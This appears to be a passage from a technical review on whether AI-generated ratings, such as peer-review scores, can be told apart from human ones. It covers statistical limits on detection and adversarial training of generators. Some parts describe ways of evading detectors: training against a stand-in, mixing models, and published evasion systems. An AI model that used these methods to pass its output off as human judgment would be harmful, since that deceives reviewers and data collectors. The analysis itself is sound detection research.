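Yet the models could tell the papers apart when Guo also asked them to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On papers from the previous year, GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, but its percentiles reached 0.72. Meister and colleagues found something similar with opinions, where the model's knowledge was better than its answers.

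The percentiles also agreed with human opinion at least as well as another human did. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer. The advantage remained when Guo converted the percentiles into the four ratings in the same proportions that humans use. So without any fine-tuning, a current model's ratings can match how often humans give each score and still depend on content as much as human ratings do.

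The models may match the reviewers' consensus too closely to pass as human. Human reviewers agree so little that one who reliably predicts the average of the others is unusual. But the confidence intervals are wide, and most include no difference between the models and the third reviewer, so this is currently only a weak clue to AI involvement.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study in which Wei and colleagues had eight models from different companies review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Eight reviewers with independent errors should do better than that, unless each is much worse than a person, so the models probably make many of the same mistakes. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together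 but no closer to the human ones.

Different models can give the same papers very different scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Google's Flash gave 150 papers an average score of 8.08, while Anthropic's Haiku gave them 3.95. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

### Does AI noise resemble human noise?

Current AI models' scores vary when they rate the same paper repeatedly, so the models can't be identified by perfect consistency. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, in which each model reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews in total. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

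Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, although Voss treats failing it as a serious failure. If all papers were equally hard to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass for about 57% of them. The changes were also small. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

How much a model's repeated scores vary depends on the model and the task. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code graded 15 university exams twice, a week apart. It gave identical marks on 96% of the multiple-choice items but on only 5 of the 15 drawings. People are presumably also less consistent when a question has no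 clear answer, so this pattern would not distinguish an AI from a human grader.

Human reviewers differ from each other much more than a model differs from itself. *The Review Lottery* (2026) recounts a 2014 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43. The organizers attributed about half of the variation in scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. *APRES* (2026) repeated the experiment with committees of LLMs and found them more consistent than the human ones. In Guo's data, one human reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Two runs of the same version of Claude Opus had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

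These figures compare repeated runs of one model with ratings from several people. Ten runs are more like one person scoring a paper ten times without remembering the earlier scores, and conferences don't collect data like that. So nobody can say whether GPT-6 Sol is more or less consistent than an individual reviewer. But if someone uses the same model to run three reviewer accounts, those accounts will probably agree with each other far more than three people would.

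Staying consistent over months is a separate problem for the imitator, because companies keep replacing their models. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. On the same papers, the first version gave a favorable rating 82% of the time and the last 12%. Running either version again changed the verdict on only one paper. A reviewer who relied on "Claude Opus" throughout the year could have gone from very generous to very harsh without noticing, which few people would do on their own.

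### Which features match so far

Score frequencies are the easiest to match. A generator with access to past human ratings can reproduce them almost exactly, though models don't do so by default. The way ratings depend on content is easier to match than its place in the list suggests, at least in peer review, where reviewers agree with each other so little that the standard for a model is low. It is probably harder to match in ratings that depend on taste.

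Models still don't match the spread of human answers within groups on opinion surveys, although fine-tuning brings them much closer. Correlations among dimensions are the least studied. J-Detector's near-perfect results on reviews with five scores show that default models get these correlations wrong, but not whether a model trained on complete sets of human scores would too. Consistency over time also still differs from that of humans, since several accounts that share a model agree too much and a single account's ratings can change in character when its model changes.

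Making one feature of the ratings more human can make another less so. Drawing each answer at random from a human distribution improves the spread, but it removes the connection between a rater's answers and makes the rater less consistent from day to day. To look human on all five features, a generator would need to simulate particular people and apply their stable tastes and standards to every item. No published experiment seems to measure all five in one system.

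## What statistics permits: limits on telling two sources apart

A detector can fail because it is poorly designed or because human and AI judgments are too similar for any method to separate. Statistical theory helps distinguish these cases by giving a minimum error rate that applies to every possible detector. This minimum depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources and on how many judgments the detector receives.

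### The smallest possible error

TV is the largest difference in probability between two sources on any event, so a big difference on one event is enough to show that TV is large. Under one prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a confidence rating of 4 in 99% of reviews, while people did so in 46%, so the TV between them is at least 0.53.

A flag is also an event. If a detector flags every judgment in some set *A*, its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the probabilities of *A* under the AI and under humans, and they can't differ by more than TV. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of AI items that the detector misses, is 1 − TPR, so

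FPR + FNR = 1 − (TPR − FPR) ≥ 1 − TV.

Statisticians know this result as Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof that the likelihood-ratio test always reaches the minimum. This test flags a judgment if the AI is at least as likely to produce it as a person is. Adding an outcome to the flagged set raises the true positive rate by the outcome's probability under the AI, and the false positive rate by its probability under humans. This lowers the summed error only if the AI's probability is higher, so the best set contains the outcomes that the AI produces more often, and ties make no difference.

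Suppose that people and an AI system rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 with these (invented) frequencies:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| AI | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| AI ÷ human | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 0.67 |

The TV is ½ × (0.08 + 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.20. The likelihood-ratio test flags every score of 3 or 4, which catches 75% of AI scores and wrongly flags 55% of human ones. It misses the other 25% of AI scores, so its two error rates sum to 80%, which equals 1 − TV. A detector that never flags anything has a summed error of 100%, so the test is a modest improvement.

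With a strict limit on false positives, a single score is almost useless for detecting AI. The AI gives a 4 1.4 times as often as people do, and no other score has a higher ratio. A detector allowed to flag only 1% of human scores can therefore catch at most 1.4% of AI scores. If 1% of all scores were AI-generated, about 1.4% of the detector's flags would be correct.

### The impossibility argument

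Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the limit on error rates into a limit on AUROC. At any false positive rate *x*, the true positive rate is at most *x* + TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, so it can't exceed the area under this ceiling:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

In the five-point example, the bound is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Anyone who wants to punish people based on a flag needs a higher TV. Catching 90% of AI items with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two sources hardly overlap.

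Detectors can't always reach the bound. In the example, the best possible detector ranks the scores by the last row of the table and gets an AUROC of only 0.61. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, there is some AI distribution for which the bound is exact, but a real AI system may not have that distribution.

The inequality doesn't make detection impossible by itself. It becomes an impossibility argument only with a further assumption, that more advanced models imitating people will get closer to them in TV. As TV approaches 0, the bound approaches 0.5, which is guessing. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, agrees that nothing prevents the AI distribution from coming arbitrarily close to the human one. (A watermark avoids the problem by deliberately widening the gap, though watermarks have an impossibility theorem of their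 own.)

The evidence for the assumption is fairly thin. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The distance between these sequences fell as the models got bigger. But grouping tokens can only hide differences, not create them, so these figures are lower bounds on the real TV. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the real distance fell.

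For ratings, whether the assumption holds depends on what the model is optimized to do. By default, even GPT-6 Astra uses each score at very different rates than people do, but Guo could make current models' score frequencies match people's by converting the models' percentiles into ratings. So the TV between human and AI ratings won't necessarily shrink as models improve, but improvement makes it easier to shrink on purpose.

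### More scores from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the impossibility argument is too pessimistic because detectors often receive more than one item. Their example is a Twitter account, which may have posted thousands of times. If the posts are independent, a detector needs on the order of 1/δ² of them to detect a fixed gap δ between the sources, however small.

The proof uses an event whose probability differs by δ between the two sources. In the five-point example, the event is a score of 3 or 4. Out of 100 scores, a person gives about 55 of these and the AI about 75. The detector counts them and flags any rater above the midpoint, 65. It makes a mistake only if the share of these scores differs from its expected value by at least δ/2, which has probability at most exp(−*n*δ²/2) for each source. The summed error is therefore at most 2·exp(−*n*δ²/2). To keep this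 bound constant when δ is ten times smaller, *n* has to be 100 times larger.

This guarantee holds for any two distributions, which makes it loose for most of them. With 100 scores and a gap of 0.20, it promises only that the summed error is at most 27%. A better bound uses the whole distribution. If *h* and *m* are the human and AI probabilities of each score, then after *n* independent scores

smallest summed error ≤ (Σ √(*h* × *m*))ⁿ.

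In the example, the sum is 0.9707, and 0.9707¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so about 100 scores are enough to reduce the summed error from 80% for one score to 5% or less. One minus the sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which determines how many samples it takes to distinguish two distributions, according to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022).

Now suppose somebody improves the AI until its frequencies are 0.09, 0.19, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.15. Each is within one percentage point of the human frequency, and the TV is 0.02.

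| | Original AI | Close imitation |
|---|---|---|
| TV for one score | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Upper bound on AUROC for one score | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Smallest summed error, one score | 80% | 98% |
| Smallest summed error, 100 scores (approximate) | 1.5% | 81% |
| Scores that guarantee a summed error of at most 5% | about 100 | about 10,500 |

A hundred scores from the close imitation are about as informative as a single score from the original AI. With 100 scores per rater, a detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of human raters would catch roughly 95% of raters that are the original AI. Even if only 1% of raters were AI, about nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

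In extending their result to AUROC, Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly assume that the best detector always achieves the upper bound of ½ + TV − TV²/2. The example shows that it may not. The likelihood-ratio test guarantees only an AUROC of at least (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.60 for a single score here. The correction changes the constant in their theorem but not the dependence on 1/δ².

They also tested the idea on text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, the second passage alone would probably have raised it only to about 0.81, so something in how they built the paired training data may have helped. In another test, paraphrasing the AI text lowered detection by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect than shorter ones. These experiments support the theory's prediction that detection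 improves with more text, though they mostly used old models like GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

### When the extra scores don't help

The 1/δ² result requires independent scores, and one person's scores usually aren't independent, because a harsh reviewer is harsh on most papers. The standard correction for averages treats *n* scores with a correlation of ρ between each pair as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 100 scores count as fewer than five, and even a million count as no more than five. More scores from the same reviewer help the detector estimate that reviewer's habits, but not whether the reviewer is a person or an AI.

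Chakraborty and colleagues have a theorem for dependent samples. They assume that the expected value of each new sample depends partly on the average of the earlier ones, with a weight ρ, and they calculate how many extra samples this requires. But if all of a rater's scores depend on each other in this way, their proof works only when ρ is less than about half of δ. For the close imitation, with a gap of 0.02, even a weight of 0.01 would be too much. Detection may still be possible beyond this limit of their proof, because dependence can also expose an AI. If people are consistently harsh or generous and the generator draws each score separately, its inconsistency is a clue.

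The scores must also come from one stable source. Suppose a worker uses the original AI for a random quarter of her ratings and does the rest herself. The TV between her scores and an ordinary person's falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and the number of scores that guarantee a summed error of 5% rises from about 100 to about 2,100. Switching between models causes a different problem, because the scores of a generous model and a harsh one can average out to something close to human. This kind of variety made J-Detector perform worse when Li and colleagues mixed several AI judges.

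The likelihood-ratio test also needs the exact probabilities for both sources. Anyone can measure a public chatbot's rating patterns by asking it for a few thousand ratings, but outsiders can't do this with a model that somebody has privately trained to pass as human. The theory puts no limit on the detector's computing power, so a generator could in principle be far from human in TV and still pass every test a real computer could run (computational indistinguishability).

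Finally, telling two sources apart requires enough scores. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, point out that how much material one source provides depends on the application. A labeling company may have thousands of ratings from one worker, many times the number needed to detect the original AI, but ICML received only about three reviews from each reviewer.

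Pooling everyone's scores gives a much larger sample, but it can show only that some reviewers used the AI, not which ones. If 5% of the scores in a pool came from the original AI, the TV between the pool and a purely human one would be 0.01, and around 53,000 independent scores would be enough to detect the difference. ICML had about that many reviews, so a conference of its size could just about detect this level of use. It would also have to know, to within a fraction of a percentage point, how often human reviewers give each score. Changes in human standards can easily shift those frequencies by more than that from one year to the next.

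### When people differ from each other

So far, "human" has meant a single distribution, which Ghosal and colleagues call unrealistic. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, analyzes detection without this assumption. He considers a university that receives one essay from a student and doesn't know how that student normally writes. The hypothesis to reject is then that the essay came from *some* student's distribution, rather than from the average human distribution. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis.

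Some students naturally write like an AI. If a student's writing is within total variation distance δ of the AI's, then by the earlier inequality, the detector's true positive rate can exceed her false positive rate by at most δ. Suppose 10% of students are within 0.05 of the AI and the university wants to catch 80% of AI essays. Each of these students then has at least a 75% chance of being falsely accused. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, its average false positive rate is at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 students.

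The university could instead require a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. The share of AI essays the detector catches is then at most 1% plus the distance between the AI's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI essays.

These numbers are illustrations, as Garland acknowledges, and nobody has measured the overlap directly. He argues that they are plausible because seven detectors in one well-known study wrongly flagged 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. But the study shows only that those detectors did badly with this group. A better detector might not, so the result doesn't prove that the TV is small. The basic argument is still sound, and it holds even if AI never improves, because a model would still resemble some people.

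The same argument applies to ratings. A human reviewer's scoring habits might lie three-quarters of the way from the average person's to the original AI's, so that she gives 3s and 4s 70% of the time. The TV between her scores and the AI's is then 0.05. Guaranteeing a summed error of 5% in telling them apart takes about 1,150 independent scores, compared with 100 for the average person. A detector tested on average reviewers could have a very low false positive rate and still wrongly flag her as an AI every year.

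Garland's limits apply to a single item from an unknown person. Among other remedies, he suggests building a profile from several pieces of a student's work. A labeling company could similarly compare a worker's ratings with her earlier ones, preferably ones she gave under supervision. This removes much of the problem, because the detector no longer has to allow for every kind of human rater. The comparison doesn't help if she used the AI from the beginning, because her baseline would then reflect the AI's habits.

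A detector that looks only for departures from the human average has the opposite problem. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) gives the standard definition of such a test, which must, with high probability, accept if the source exactly matches a known distribution and reject if the TV distance between them is at least ε. Nobody's ratings exactly match the human average, so with a thousand scores from each worker, a sensitive test would flag honest people for their own tastes. More data therefore helps only if the test allows for normal differences between people.

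### Learning a distribution and testing for it

The number of possible outcomes, *k*, affects both how many human ratings an imitator needs to copy people and how many of the imitator's ratings a detector needs to find the remaining errors.

An imitator has to learn the probability of every outcome. According to *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019), on the order of *k*/ε² samples are enough to learn any distribution over *k* outcomes to within a TV of ε. A detector only has to determine whether the samples come from a distribution other than the human one. If it has the exact human distribution but no information about the imitator's, it needs on the order of √*k*/ε² samples, and *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) shows that no method can do better in the worst case.

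*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) mentions an example that explains the square root. Suppose that people use all *k* outcomes equally often, while the imitator uses only a random half of them. If the detector isn't told which half, the first few ratings give it no information, because a person might have given any of them. The only clue is that the imitator's outcomes repeat sooner, and repeats start to appear after about √*k* ratings. The detector can therefore catch the imitator long before it could list the outcomes that the imitator avoids.

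A single score from 1 to 5 has five possible outcomes. The five ratings in HelpSteer2, each from 0 to 4, have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The table gives sample sizes for ε = 0.05 without constant factors, so the comparisons are more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

| | One score (*k* = 5) | Five linked scores (*k* = 3,125) |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings needed to learn the distribution, *k*/ε² | 2,000 | 1,250,000 |
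| Imitator's ratings needed to detect an error of ε, √*k*/ε² | about 900 | about 22,000 |

A single score is easy to copy because 2,000 human ratings are not hard to find. Five linked scores are much harder to copy because the imitator needs 625 times as many examples, while the detector needs only 25 times as many.

In practice, the imitator still has a large advantage, because it can learn from everyone's ratings while the detector has only those of the suspected account. With *N* human examples, the imitator's error is about √(*k*/*N*), and substituting this for ε shows that the detector needs about *N*/√*k* ratings. NeurIPS reviews have five scores with 3,200 possible combinations, and J-Detector's training set contained about 63,000 of these reviews. Detecting an imitator that learned from a set this size would take roughly 1,100 reviews, more than anyone writes for a conference. With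 a single five-point score, it would take about 28,000.

A detector can work with far fewer reviews from the suspect if it also knows the imitator's distribution, perhaps because the same system has been caught on other accounts. The square root of *k* then drops out, and the number of reviews required is on the order of 1/ε², which would be about 20 in the NeurIPS example.

A detector that has only a sample of human ratings need not do much worse. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives the number of ratings needed from each source as the larger of *k*^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √*k*/ε². For both columns of the table, the larger term is still √*k*/ε². *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) also covers the case where the human sample is larger than the suspect's.

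This probably exaggerates how hard five linked scores are to copy. The formula *k*/ε² allows for any distribution, including one where 3,125 combinations have unrelated probabilities. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) starts from the same count, where *n* variables with *k* values each have *kⁿ* joint outcomes. If the five scores were independent, the imitator would need only four probabilities for each, or 20 numbers instead of 3,124. Real reviews are somewhere in between, since most of the correlation comes from good papers getting high scores on everything. A model can learn this from far fewer than a million examples. The same structure may also help the detector. *Testing Identity of Multidimensional Histograms* (2018) notes that the number of outcomes may be the wrong measure of difficulty when a distribution has structure.

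Producing human-looking scores can also be easier than learning how human scores are distributed. A program that copied complete sets of scores from old reviews would reproduce the correlations between scores without learning anything. But those scores, like the coin-tossing generator's, would have no connection to the papers under review.

### A formula for detectability

Li and colleagues combine several of these factors in one formula, which they use to explain J-Detector's results:

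detectability = 1 − exp(−β · *m* · *d* · log *S* · Δ²).

Here *m* is the group size, *d* is the number of scores in each judgment, *S* is the number of points on the scale, and Δ is the TV between human and AI judgments. The constant β depends on the dataset and the model. For pairwise comparisons, *S* is the number of possible answers, such as seven on HelpSteer3. For a ranking of *k* candidates, *S* is the number of possible orders, *k*!.

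The group size and Δ² come from the theory of repeated samples, where the summed error shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate roughly proportional to the squared gap. The rest is less secure, because Li and colleagues treat *m* · *d* · log *S* as the number of independent observations without deriving this. In their experiments, detection improved with more judgments, more scores and finer scales, as the formula predicts. But the formula has a free constant for each dataset and model, which makes it hard to test anything beyond the direction of these effects.

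Counting *d* scores as *d* observations is right only if the scores are independent. If a reviewer gives the same number for soundness, presentation and contribution, the second and third scores add no information. The formula can also understate detectability. In the earlier example, two policies each have 50% support, and 90% of people support both or neither. A generator that answers each question separately matches both frequencies, so Δ is 0 for either question alone and the formula would give a detectability of 0, even though the TV for the pair of answers is 0.40. Using 0.40 as Δ and multiplying by *d* would count the benefit of asking two questions twice, because 0.40 already includes it.

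The scale has a similar problem, as the five-point example shows. If a company merges scores 3 and 4, almost no information is lost, because the AI gives both more often than people do, and by nearly the same ratio. The number of scores needed to guarantee a summed error of 5% stays at about 100. The TV also stays at 0.20, but log *S* falls from 1.61 to 1.39, so the formula predicts that each score will provide 14% less evidence. Merging 2 and 3 instead does make detection harder, because people favor one of these scores and the AI favors the other. The TV falls to 0.13, and the requirement rises to about 133 scores. The loss depends on whether the merged scores distinguish people from the AI, not on how many points are left on the scale.

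By the same reasoning, replacing a 10-point scale with a 100-point one doubles log *S* but may not help. If people and the AI both use only multiples of ten, the extra points go unused. If people round to the nearest ten and the AI gives scores like 73, a handful of ratings could be enough to tell them apart. Instructing the AI to round would remove that clue.

The formula is still useful for seeing who controls what. The organization that collects the judgments can choose the form and the scale, and has some influence over how many items each person rates. The generator's developer controls the gap Δ, which is squared in the formula. If the developer halves Δ, the organization needs four times as many judgments from each rater to tell the two sources apart as reliably as before.

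## What happens when a generator is trained against the detector

The theory so far treats people and the AI system as two fixed sources. In practice, a developer can retrain a generator whenever a detector detects its output, and the detector's developer can retrain the detector in response. The outcome then depends on how similar the two sources were at the start, what each side knows, and who retrains last.

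### The game and its ideal ending

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, turned this contest into a way of training generators, and compared it to counterfeiters competing with the police. Their detector outputs *D*(*x*), the estimated probability that an item *x* is real, so a low value means AI. Training the detector raises the value

*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real items + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over generated items,

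while training the generator lowers it.

For a fixed generator, the best detector has a simple formula. If people produce *x* with probability *h* and the AI produces it with probability *m*, then *x* contributes *h* log *D* + *m* log(1 − *D*) to the value, which is highest when *D* = *h*/(*h* + *m*). For the five-point scale from the previous section, this gives:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
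| Human | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| AI | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Best *D* | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

With the best detector, *V* equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The generator therefore cannot push *V* below −log 4, or about −1.386, and it reaches that minimum only by copying the human distribution exactly. The best detector then outputs ½ for every item. In the example, *V* is −1.329, so the AI has not yet matched the human distribution.

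Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that the game reaches this ending, but only if both sides have unlimited capacity, the detector reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and the generator can adjust its distribution directly. Real systems adjust the parameters of a neural network instead, and Goodfellow acknowledges in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence results don't apply to them. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), real training can cycle without converging, or the generator can end up producing only a few kinds of output.

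The example can produce both failures. If the generator is trained against the detector in the table and the detector never changes, the generator's best strategy is to give everything a 1, the score with the highest *D*. Its average *D* is then 0.83, compared with 0.53 for people, so it looks more human to the detector than people do. But its TV from people has risen from 0.20 to 0.90, and a retrained detector would catch it almost immediately. The generator could then switch to giving only 5s until the next retraining, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

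### Why passing one detector proves less

The ideal ending requires the best possible detector. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that fooling a detector of limited size proves little about a generator. Suppose a generator only repeats items from a fixed list of human examples. A detector with *p* parameters can't distinguish it from people by more than ε if the list has around *p*/ε² entries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A detector this small can draw a limited range of boundaries between human and AI, and whichever one it draws, its average output on a list this long is close to its average output on human examples in general.

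With 20 parameters and an ε of 0.1, the list needs about 2,000 entries. If the items are written comments, people could produce vastly more than 2,000 of them, so the total variation distance between the two sources is close to 1 even though the detector is nearly guessing. Giving the detector more human examples doesn't help, because it lacks capacity.

Arora and Zhang checked whether this happens in practice in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). They trained image generators against detectors of different sizes and found that the variety of the images grew roughly in proportion to the size of the detector before leveling off. With the two smallest detectors, a batch of 400 images contained duplicates at least half the time, as if the generator could produce only about 115,000 different images. The detectors missed the duplicates because they judged images one at a time,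 but a simple search for repeats across a batch found them.

A better choice of test can therefore matter more than a bigger detector. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that detectors designed for a particular family of generators can, in principle, detect when a generator's output lacks variety. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of a badly chosen test, using a language with only two words. If an AI uses each word half of the time, both words are equally likely under the AI, and a detector that looks only at this likelihood cannot tell the AI's text from a person's. If people use one of the words 90% of the time, counting words would expose the AI. On real text, the AdaDetectGPT detector learns from examples how to use the word probabilities, and it improved on the best fixed alternative by 12.5% to 37% when it had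 access to the model that wrote the text.

Arora and colleagues also asked whether the game has a stable ending. If each player must settle on a single move, rock-paper-scissors has none, and neither does the contest over 1s and 5s. If players can randomize, a stable ending exists, and in this game the generator wins. A mixture of roughly *p*/ε² generators, again ignoring logarithmic factors, leaves a detector with *p* parameters almost no better than guessing. A single network with about *p*² parameters can do the same. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to run a small classifier against a large model, but the theorem shows only that such a generator exists, and training might not find it.

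### Differences that no feasible test can find

Computational indistinguishability is a weaker condition than statistical equality (a TV of 0). The sources may be very different, but no test that runs in a reasonable time can exploit the difference. Formally, for every efficient test *A* and every constant *c*,

|P(*A* flags an item from source 1) − P(*A* flags an item from source 2)| < 1/*nᶜ*

once *n*, which measures the size of the problem, is large enough. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*.

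The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If it turns 128 random bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so its total variation distance from true randomness is almost exactly 1. Someone with unlimited computing power could list every string it can produce and check whether a given string is among them. But nobody can try 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and for a good generator there should be no shortcut. In his primer *Pseudorandom Generators*, Goldreich calls randomness in this sense "subjective to the observer".

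Goldreich (1990) proved in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if efficient programs can produce two very different sources that no efficient test can tell apart. Cryptographers generally believe that pseudorandom generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

Ordinary training may achieve something similar without cryptography. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies models trained to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a set of documents. It proves that if training finds the best model of a suitable size, no detector below a certain size can distinguish the model's output from the training documents by looking at *k* tokens at a time. A working detector could be used to improve the model, so no such detector can exist once the model can't be improved further. Specifically, if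 a detector flags the model's text more often than the real text by a margin of α, making the flagged continuations slightly less likely reduces the model's error by at least an amount proportional to α²/*k*.

The theorem covers an older type of network, and its guaranteed running time grows exponentially with *k*. It also assumes that training finds the best model, which isn't guaranteed. Chatbots then receive further training that isn't meant to make them write like the original documents, so the theorem doesn't imply that their text is undetectable. But it does show that a generator that learns to imitate people well enough can defeat a detector without any information about the detector.

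### What decides the outcome

The generator that gives only 1s evades a fixed detector but is easily caught once the detector is retrained. A detector that is never updated after release is therefore vulnerable, however good its published results. Even frequent retraining doesn't guarantee detection, because the generator's output may eventually become so similar to people's that little difference is left to detect.

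Tewari points out that an adversary who knows a detection score can tune a model against it. Even yes-or-no verdicts are useful in large numbers. Estimating a pass rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes almost 400 verdicts, which are easy to collect from a detector that anyone can query. They are much harder to collect if a labeling company's only response is to close suspicious accounts at the end of the month. Delaying verdicts makes them less informative, but the company also accepts bad labels for longer, and honest workers deserve to be told what they did wrong.

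If the detector is secret, the generator's developer has to train against a stand-in, which may have different weaknesses. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm the detector's false positive rate, and it doesn't help much against a generator that simply imitates people well. A reasonable compromise is to keep the details private and let an independent organization test the detector. A company can also choose at random which of several tests to apply, so that even a cheat who knows all of them can't tell which one to beat.

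A company that keeps the ratings it collects can test them again years later, and the generator can't revise them in the meantime. By then the company may have a better detector, more ratings from the same account, or a copy of the generator. A copy could make detection much easier. In the earlier NeurIPS example, knowing the imitator's distribution reduced the number of reviews needed from about 1,100 to about 20.

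Testing again later requires the original records, including which account rated which item, not just the totals. It helps a developer, who can drop suspicious labels and retrain a reward model, more than a conference, which can't easily withdraw an acceptance two years later. Repeated testing also creates more false accusations. Ten independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would together wrongly flag about 1% of honest people.

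A worker who uses a chatbot to save time will not use an evasion system that takes longer than doing the task, but somebody trying to manipulate a valuable leaderboard might. Evasion can also make the output worse, which matters a great deal for an essay but hardly at all for a comment that nobody reads.

### Results against text detectors

Nearly all the evidence on optimized generators concerns written text. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, September 2026) describes a system that reduced the detection rate of the commercial detector Pangram from 77% to 24%. Output quality generally stayed above 90% of its original level, but the cost per query rose by up to 30 times. The system had no access to Pangram's verdicts, so keeping the detector secret would not have stopped it. Dhingra and Pruthi urge detection companies to add this kind of text to their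 training data. That would probably help at first, but they consider it unclear whether this text will remain different from human writing as models get larger.

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) comes closer to the fourth level of opponent, a generator trained against a detector. The model's success rate against a stand-in detector rose from 1.5% to 98.5%. In a public contest against detectors it had never encountered, its entries came only sixth and seventh. The model had passed mainly by writing shorter and simpler texts with a less varied vocabulary, much as the toy generator learned to give only 1s. This leaves a new trace that a retrained detector could check for.

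Some attempts to evade detection fail, and some that succeed are easy to block. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that paraphrasing made AI text easier to detect. Another attack succeeded 41% of the time, but a small change to how the detector processes its input cut that rate to 2%. However, the same detector wrongly flagged 76% of human-written academic texts, apparently because it treated formality as a sign of AI. That makes it useless for peer review, even though it resists several attacks.

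The best long-running test is the yearly Voight-Kampff contest. "Builders" submit detectors to PAN, a series of text forensics contests, and "breakers" submit disguised AI texts to ELOQUENT, a partner project. Wiegmann, Karlgren and colleagues found that the strongest detectors in the 2024 edition held up across 70 test conditions, although very short texts were among the hardest. The task was easier that year because detectors received one human text and one AI text and only had to identify which was which.

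In 2025 the detectors had to judge each text separately, and the breakers did much better. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that the best breaker's result improved about 13-fold and attributes this to better use of the models, not better models. Some of the improvement presumably came from the detectors' harder task.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors. The winner, which was trained partly on disguised AI texts, missed only 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. The runner-up missed 10.7% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. The most successful set of disguised texts got past the average detector about 62% of the time, though each set contained only 22 texts.

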